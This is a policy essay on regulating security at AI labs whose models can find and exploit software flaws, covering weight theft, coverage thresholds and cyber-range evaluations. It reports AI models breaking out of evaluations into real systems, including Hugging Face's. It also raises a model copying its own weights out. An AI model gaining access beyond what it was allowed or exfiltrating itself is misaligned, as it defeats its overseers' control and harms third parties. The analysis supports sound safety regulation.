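# Regulating Security at AI Labs Whose Models Can Find and Exploit Software Vulnerabilities

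## What the rules would protect, and from whom

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though each law defines the term differently. During 2026 their strongest models became able to find unknown flaws in widely used software and to break into computer networks without human help. Anyone who steals such a model, or uses one without permission, gains much the same abilities, so the companies' security has become a matter of public safety. A government that wants to regulate that security has to decide what the duty is meant to protect, which companies owe it, how strong their defences must be and how to tell whether they comply.

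### Weights, safeguards and flaws

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training until its outputs are good enough to use, and they are stored as a computer file. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage estimates that a trillion weights take up a few terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal that governments approve frontier models in advance, treats obtaining the file as equivalent to having trained the model, without the cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. That is nearly right, but a thief would still need a large number of specialised chips to run the model, so fewer people would have reason to steal it.

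Some of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests are refusals trained into its weights. Others are separate filters that read the traffic going in and out and block parts of it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card* describes one model in two forms. Fable 5, for the public, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the same underlying ability but goes to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the filters, which run on the company's servers, and can train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore compares stolen weights to openly published ones, "potentially without any of the mitigations".

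A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The code that tracks which network packets have arrived checked the end of a reported range but not its start. An attacker who supplied a wildly wrong start could make a number overflow, so that two contradictory conditions were both evaluated as true and the machine crashed. Until Anthropic told the maintainers, this was a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet patched.

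An exploit is the working code, or the sequence of steps, that turns a vulnerability into unauthorised access or control. Many vulnerabilities never lead to one. A vulnerability can also remain dangerous after a patch is released. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, while many machines go on running the old version.

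Attackers and defenders both start by reading code closely for places where it doesn't behave as the programmer intended, but a model may acquire the two sets of skills at different times. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws but almost useless at writing exploits. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, could do both, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to. Carlini and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A company can therefore produce a hacking tool while trying to build a better programmer, and a regulator cannot easily order it to leave out the offensive skills. The same researchers expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, which feed software random input to make it crash, but concede that attackers could have the advantage first.

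### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Selected organisations got access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Anthropic still had to develop safeguards able to catch the model's most dangerous outputs. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similarly restricted release.

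Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview was voluntary. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes it to the large increase in the model's capabilities. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes a passage from the card saying that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. American law did not require it either, so another company with the same model could have sold it to everyone. The law firm CMS found in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that California's statute on frontier AI did not prohibit the release of a model with catastrophic risks and capped fines at $1 million per violation.

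Some security experts doubted that the model was as exceptional as Anthropic made out. Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, written with David Lie, complained that the company had published its successes without the rate of false alarms, and noted that the security firm Aisle had reproduced many of the examples with smaller public models. But their main objection holds whether or not Mythos Preview was unique. A private firm was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and the cost of its mistakes would fall on people who "never had a say". (If cheaper models can do the same work, that is a reason to look beyond one company. It is hardly a reason to relax.)

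Proposals to regulate lab security predate 2026. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposed required controls for model weights, *Certified Safe* called for approval before training, partly to prevent theft, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked how to price "AI security-related externalities". In June 2026 a leading developer joined in, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws had been right for an earlier stage and that binding rules should now follow, including strong security standards for weights.

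### Four things to guard

The weights are the obvious thing to protect, because a company can cancel an account but nobody can recall a copied file. Foreign intelligence services are the gravest threat. They can get the chips to run a stolen model, and stealing one can cost less than training one. Brundage notes that the Stuxnet attack reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and expected training a single frontier model to cost more than that soon, if it did not already. Insiders are also a threat. In March 2024 US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) took the case as a sign of what was coming.

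The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts could still have gone undetected or unreported, since skilled spies leave little trace and victims have little reason to announce a loss. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. As ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises it, a lab at that level can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

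People can also misuse a model without obtaining its weights. A restricted model runs on the lab's servers, and anyone with valid credentials can use it, so the lab must also protect access from dishonest customers, criminals with stolen passwords and its own contractors. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its systems. They could access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

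Customers can also copy some of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and securing the model's weights does not prevent it. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

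The rules would also cover the boundary around a model under test, where the threat is the model itself. To measure how well a model can hack, developers switch off its safeguards and set it to attack practice systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of such a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computers. Such breaches need not involve the model's weights. According to a note in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the test computer that the model controlled was separate from the system that held the weights. A lab could therefore keep its weights safe and still fail to keep a model out of someone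 else's network. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, raises one case that involves both dangers, in which a model running inside the company could copy its own weights out.

The last item gets the least attention. A lab that runs one of these models over the world's software accumulates a list of unpatched flaws. In April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched, partly because people have to check each serious report before it goes to the software's maintainers. The company allows up to 135 days after a report before it publishes the details. Spies and criminals would want that list, and an insider could sell it to either. A thief could use it without chips or knowledge of AI, and some entries would come with a working exploit. The list loses value as flaws are patched, whereas someone who stole the model's weights could keep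 finding new flaws.

Most of the debate has been about model weights alone. The 2024 study that RAND (2024) announced as a playbook for labs is about securing weights, and Amodei's proposed security standards would protect them. A statute modelled on this work would leave the flaw store and the test boundary to each company's judgement, unless another clause covered them.

### Whether labs would buy enough security unprompted

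The main argument for a legal duty is economic. An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it, and the theft of a dangerous model looks like a large one. Suppose a security measure costs *c*, mostly in slower research, and lowers the chance of a theft by *p*, and that a theft would cost the lab *L* and everyone else *E*. A lab that counts only its own costs will adopt the measure if *c* is less than *pL*, but society would benefit from it whenever *c* is less than *p*(*L* + *E*). The lab will therefore forgo measures that cost between *pL* and *p*(*L* + *E*), even though they are worth having.

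Suppose a security measure costs $200 million and cuts the chance of theft by two percentage points, and that a theft would cost the lab $5 billion and outsiders $50 billion. The measure would reduce the lab's expected losses by only $100 million, so the lab would decline it, even though it would reduce total expected losses by $1.1 billion. The $50 billion figure is plausible. Anthropic cites a rough estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, so a stolen model that raised that cost by a tenth for one year would do $50 billion of damage.

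There are reasons to think *L* is small compared with *E*. A thief who steals weights only copies them, so the lab still has its model and its customers. A rival company that sold the stolen model would hurt the lab, but an intelligence service that quietly used it to break into hospitals and ministries would not take away any subscribers. Brundage points out that the public may never learn of a breach, in which case the company suffers no direct consequences. Liability for damages would only partly correct this, because a firm cannot pay for harm greater than its assets. An essay in Lawfare lists this limit, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, and the race between frontier companies among the reasons they underinvest in safety. The race also raises *c*, since each week of delay for security gives competitors a week to gain ground.

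One argument against such rules is that labs already guard their weights, which are among the most valuable things they own. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, OpenAI sped up an overhaul of its security. The Ukrainian news site Babel, relaying a Financial Times report, described fingerprint checks on some rooms, isolated computers for much of OpenAI's technology, and a rule that nothing connects to the internet without specific approval. Anthropic went further in late November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect weights better, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. Six weeks is a long delay when a few months often separate the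 leading American labs. On this view, *L* is already large enough to justify most worthwhile measures, and a legal duty would mainly add paperwork.

Both sides can accept that the labs' security falls short of stopping a capable state. Anthropic acknowledged this in its August 2026 risk report and added that no leading developer had reached the level required. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to The Free Press Journal's summary of the report, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The labs may fall short because they are unwilling to pay for better security, as the externality argument implies, or because they are unable to do better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they lack the classified intelligence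 about attackers that governments hold, and Brundage wrote in 2025 that hardware protections which keep weights encrypted in use did not yet work for full-size models. If inability is the cause, a duty to do better will achieve little until governments share what they know and help pay for the research.

The strongest evidence for the externality argument would be a list of security measures that are known to work and that labs could afford but have not taken. RAND published such a list in May 2024. Its priorities included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. RAND found that none of the priorities was in wide use, although labs could carry out all of them within a year. An outside audit against the same list today would largely settle whether the argument still holds. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic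 has since strengthened some controls and finds less public detail about OpenAI.

It would also help to know how labs protect things whose loss would mainly hurt outsiders, such as the store of flaws, or the internal versions of models that researchers keep without safeguards and never sell. If labs defend these as well as their most valuable commercial assets, the case for a duty is weaker. OpenAI's tightening of security in 2025 supports the case for a duty, since a competitor prompted it. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest alone, and it is the best evidence the opponents of regulation have. Yet in the same post Amodei asked for legislation that would make every frontier company assess its security risks before training a new model. That is a natural request from a firm that is willing to pay for security and worried about rivals that are not.

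## Which developers and models the rules cover

A law that applies to every frontier company needs a test, or trigger, to identify them. It must be possible to apply the trigger early, because a model's weights need protection as soon as they exist. Legislators have based triggers on the computing power used to train a model, the cost of training it, the developer's revenue or research spending, and designation by an agency. They could also use a model's hacking ability, but that can't be measured until the model exists.

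Each year, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine what SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test for a security duty should also cover the models that a thief would most want.

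### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models a good estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. Many current models send each token through only part of the network, and for those N counts only the active parameters.

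Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but below the usual American threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. That exceeds the American threshold if the law counts later training.

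SB 53's computation total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill whose text dates from 22 July, has almost the same wording. The EU act's recitals count the computation used to improve a model before release, and they expressly include generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Neither American text mentions synthetic data. A developer could therefore use an enormous amount of computation to generate training data for a small model with a larger one, and argue that none of it belongs in the smaller model's total.

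Compute fits California's criteria that a threshold be simple and possible to determine early. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead, so it knows roughly how large a training run will be. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models to decide which safeguards they need. The EU act works a little like this. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a developer above 10^25 operations must meet the act's safety duties unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

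### Cost, revenue and spending

Training cost is roughly proportional to compute. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large training run, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and so did the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025.

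A cost test loosens as chips get cheaper. If chips cost $1 an hour, the same run costs $70 million and falls outside the law, although the model is just as dangerous. Cost is also hard to verify, since a lab may own its chips or rent them at a discount from an investor. SB 1047 dealt with this by using average market prices.

Legislators use revenue tests to spare companies that could not afford to comply, although revenue has very little to do with danger. In July 2025, the California Assembly's privacy committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53, explicitly to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A later California Assembly (2025) analysis records the increase to $500 million. Companies that cross only the compute threshold still have to publish a more basic report.

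Most of the American texts combine a revenue test with a compute test because either one alone would cover too many companies. A revenue test would include supermarkets and banks, while a compute test would include more and more developers as the price of computation falls. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, concluded that rules based on compute must either cover a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Using both tests limits the rules to companies that do frontier work and can afford lawyers and guards.

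| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Model test (training operations) | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None |
| SB 53, California | In force | More than 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million annual revenue |
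| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | Bill, July text | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Bill, July text | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| Anthropic's proposal | Company proposal since June 2026 | 10^25 | Aimed at large developers |

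The FRONTIER Act's figures may change, because Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version of the bill in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The state laws may spread. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Requiring two conditions leaves a gap, because a developer can avoid being covered by failing just one. A lab that had raised $5 billion, spent most of it on research and sold nothing would not be a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, whatever it had trained, because it would have no revenue. SB 53 also has a time lag. A company whose revenue goes from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not owe the fuller duties until January 2028.

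Leaving out these companies weakens a security law, because a small lab with a dangerous model has the least money to guard it and the least to pay in damages if someone steals it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

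### Most Claude models fall below the American line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covers both statements in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

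The compute threshold matters more for security than for most other duties, because the security duty covers only the weights of models above it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, but it defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act links its definitions in the same way. A developer that has ever trained a model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so Anthropic could well be covered as a company while most of its 2026 models are not. If a spy copied one of those models, the spy would have a model at or near the frontier, and Anthropic might not have broken any statutory duty to protect it.

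Compute is also hard to check from outside. McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Outsiders who relied on such estimates would have misjudged whether some models met the compute threshold, so compute does poorly on California's third criterion. A regulator could make a more accurate estimate from the lab's records, but it would first need a reason to ask for them.

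I doubt the threshold is adequate, even if a single company's disclosure is weak evidence and its rivals may still need larger training runs.

A trigger has to catch efficient developers as well as wasteful ones, and efficiency is improving quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 3 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU threshold.

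Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 training operations for large developers. Lowering the threshold tenfold would help, but if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the change would offset only about 15 months of progress. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if its research were unrestricted. Compute would still matter a great deal to that developer for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and a count of one model's training compute can miss much of that use.

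A count of training compute leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in *More compute, more capability* that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computation on each attempt. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in what they can do for a well-funded user.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as a different measure for limits that the labs would share. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so a lower number is better. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in data and algorithms. But a lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's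 index of general ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have caught the weaker model first. Loss also has a serious defect as a legal trigger. 机器之心 relays Kaplan's warning that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't choose models by their loss.

### Who can move the line

If the right threshold changes every year, someone needs the power to adjust it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official must review at least every two years whether an increase is warranted.

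The same subsection directs the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. Suppose that in 2028 the official finds that models with 2 × 10^25 operations can break into hospital networks. The criteria then call for a lower threshold, but only Congress can lower one. A mistaken increase might be just as hard to reverse, because that would also mean lowering a threshold.

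There is a decent argument for a threshold that can only rise. It assures small companies that an agency cannot quietly extend its reach to them, and a fixed threshold would cover more new models each year, according to the forecast in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

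A moving threshold like this suits a law meant to keep the public informed about the frontier, but it suits a security law much less well. A stolen model that can break into a hospital's computers remains dangerous even after someone trains a larger one, though it may become somewhat less useful if defenders have used the larger model to find and patch the same flaws. As long as algorithms improve faster than defences, the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model will fall, and the regulator needs to be able to lower the threshold to match.

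California's legislature decides which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change this by regulation, but the final version provides only for yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027. The EU act, by contrast, lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

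Designation works better as a backstop than as the main test. It is the most direct way to cover an efficient model that falls below a threshold, but it is also the least predictable for developers, who cannot know before training whether an official will designate them. A company may also contest the decision while its weights remain on poorly defended machines.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

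Security is largely a property of the company, not of each model. The same employees, buildings and networks serve several models at once, and an intruder who gets into them may reach whichever model is most valuable. The store of unpatched flaws and the boundary around test systems also belong to the company. A rule that applies to each model separately invites disputes about which copy or version counts, a distinction that would not matter to an intruder.

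Entity-based regulation avoids this by covering developers based on facts about the developer, then applying the duty to everything dangerous they hold. Research spending is the most promising fact to use. It covers rich labs that have no product, appears in accounts that auditors can check, and does not depend on the size of any one training run. Kaplan's point about compute supports using it. If staying at the frontier still takes vast resources for experiments, total spending should help identify frontier developers even after the size of individual runs no longer does.

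Unreleased models strengthen the case. Anthropic's figures include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for its best public model. Such a model is probably the most attractive target at the company. SB 53 covers developers once they have begun training a frontier model, whether or not they release it. The EU act's definition of a general-purpose model, as Kodama and Chen quote it, excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, so a company that kept its strongest model for itself could argue that the duties had not yet begun.

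*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group whose advice led to SB 53, judged general thresholds based on the developer undesirable and preferred compute combined with other measures. Company-level tests can cover large companies that spend heavily on AI that poses no hacking danger, such as a carmaker with a billion-dollar programme for driverless vehicles. Rules can exclude these companies by covering only developers of general-purpose models, as most of the American definitions already do.

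The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, uses a wide range of company facts to determine which developers it covers. These include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, research spending or AI revenue above $500 million a year, and more than 500 employees in AI work, alongside the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. The measure also has a separate requirement about the capability of the systems. Some of these facts are easy to verify, but headcount and valuation are weak evidence of danger, and a company can keep its headcount down by using contractors.

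Companies could also split themselves up to stay under a revenue threshold, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act combine the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. SB 53 covers control "directly or indirectly", but the July text of the FRONTIER Act refers only to control through an intermediary. Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting error, but it could let a company just under the revenue threshold avoid the rules.

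Small developers are harder to regulate, and no spending threshold solves that problem. A startup can take a powerful model whose weights are public and train it further for hacking at little cost. SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run together with that used in later changes, so on one reading the startup becomes a frontier developer as soon as it modifies a large enough model. That reading might burden hundreds of harmless projects while exempting a startup that began with an efficient model trained with under 10^26 operations. Any new hacking ability the startup adds needs protecting, but requiring it to guard the original weights makes little sense because anyone can download them.

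A spending test seems the better way to bring large developers under the security duty, with designation for the occasional small developer whose model proves dangerous. Compute can still serve as an early sign that a company should notify the regulator. California may move towards wider coverage in any case. In November 2026 the governor's office published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow.

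Even a good definition of "developer" leaves out other companies that handle the weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE and SB 53 place obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power. A lab that runs its models in a rented data centre depends on the operator's staff and physical security. The law could require the lab to put security terms in its contracts, or it could regulate the operator directly. Contracts are simpler, but they give the regulator no power over an operator that breaks them, and a lab may be reluctant to sue the company that supplies most of its computing power.

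## Measuring when vulnerability discovery becomes dangerous

Compute and spending can help identify the developers worth watching, but neither shows whether a particular model can break into anything. Testing that requires having the model attack software and networks and measuring what it achieves. A law can then set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which stronger duties begin. Choosing that level is hard because defenders want nearly all the abilities that a hacking test measures.

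### What the tests measure, and who needs it

The simplest tests ask a model to reproduce a known flaw. The tester supplies a description of a published vulnerability, or the patch that fixed it, and checks whether the model can trigger the flaw in an unpatched copy of the software. Marking is easy because the tester has the answer, though the answer may also be in the model's training data. Defenders need this skill to learn which of their machines are exposed, and attackers need it to exploit flaws that are already public, which, as Xiao and colleagues point out, cause a large share of real-world harm.

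To test whether a model can find new flaws, the tester gives it a program's source code and no hint of where to look. Automatic tools can confirm most errors in how the program handles memory, but a human has to judge flaws in logic, such as a login page that admits the wrong person without crashing. Finding new flaws is the ability defenders need most, because they can't patch a flaw they don't know about.

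Defenders as well as attackers write working exploits, because doing so helps them decide which flaws to fix first. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. Judging from the source code, a standard protection might have blocked attacks on the flaw. Only when the model wrote an exploit did it become clear that the compiler had left that protection out of the affected function. The exploit gave anyone on the internet complete control of the server without a password.

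The most demanding tests use a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must chain many steps until it controls the important machines. Companies pay penetration testers to do this to their own systems.

So a regulator can't set the threshold at a skill that only attackers want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading AI companies, acknowledges that setting and testing cyber thresholds can be difficult. The Forum also advises companies to describe specific attack scenarios and identify the bottlenecks that a model could remove. On that approach, writing reliable exploits or running a long intrusion matters more than finding one more bug, because those two tasks have needed scarce experts.

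The overlap with defence is a bigger problem for rules on release than for rules on security. If a regulator bars the public from using a model that is good at finding flaws, hospitals and volunteer programmers lose a tool. They can still use the model through the lab's servers if the regulator only orders the lab to guard the weights. The exception is a developer that would otherwise have published the weights. A legislator can therefore apply the security duty to less capable models than any limit on access would cover.

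### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's tests from April 2026 show how suddenly models can get better at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript code, and all were fixed in the next version. In several hundred attempts, it turned them into working exploits only twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 other cases. These exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running by itself, which is easier than taking over the whole browser.

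The company also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program accepts input. It grades the worst crash the model causes on a five-step scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 got no further than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched targets.

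In a third test, the researchers gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write code that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. But Linux's layered defences prevented the model from producing a working attack from outside the machine, even after several thousand scans of the same kernel.

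People without security expertise could use these skills too. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The search was also cheap, with a thousand runs over OpenBSD costing less than $20,000 and producing several dozen findings.

Anthropic hired outside experts to check 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. This only partly addresses Schneier's complaint that false alarms went unreported, because the company filtered the reports before the experts saw them. The figure therefore does not show how many false leads the model produced.

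The other reply, which Schneier and Lie took from the security firm Aisle, was that smaller public models could reproduce many of the findings. This reply carries less weight if the smaller models were given the faulty function, because finding it is most of the work when a project has thousands of files. A fair comparison would use whole projects, including much sound code, and count how often each model raised a false alarm. The amount of human help also matters. Carlini and colleagues note that another company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with a person guiding it, whereas Mythos Preview did it unaided.

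Still, the objection exposes a weakness in any threshold based on what a model can do alone. Real attackers can be skilled operators, and a small model with a skilled operator may be as dangerous as a large model without one.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview separately in April. It began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit one isolated weakness to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, whereas no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

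AISI then tested models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. On a second range, which simulates industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers.

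Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, was unimpressed by the AI's 70% failure rate. He estimated that each AI success cost $2,900 to $3,500, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert who would need 14 hours and succeed every time. With AISI's estimate of 20 hours, the human would cost about $2,500 to $3,800, roughly the same as the AI.

By December the comparison was no longer close. AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the network of a fictional research company, with three separate systems of Windows accounts for corporate staff, management and research. The builders encrypted or signed its internal traffic, installed software that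 blocks known attacks, and did not deliberately leave a way in.

Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no password. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research division's chief administrator password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429; an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI thinks it might with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

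A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended. A wrongly configured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". A regulator can therefore conclude little from the result about whether the models could have got past the outer defences. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still valid, since the older model presumably had the same advantage and failed anyway.

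A more serious limitation is that no defenders were watching the network, so the models didn't need to work quickly or avoid detection. AISI had also switched off one Windows protection for stored passwords because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found little progress in stealth. Astra scored 52% on tasks that involve evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws.

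Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models might be able to break into some British companies' networks unaided. Both judgements seem right. Regulators need not wait for proof that a model can compromise the best-defended companies before imposing a security duty, because many hospitals and councils are less well defended than Zero Energy.

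### How little ten runs can establish

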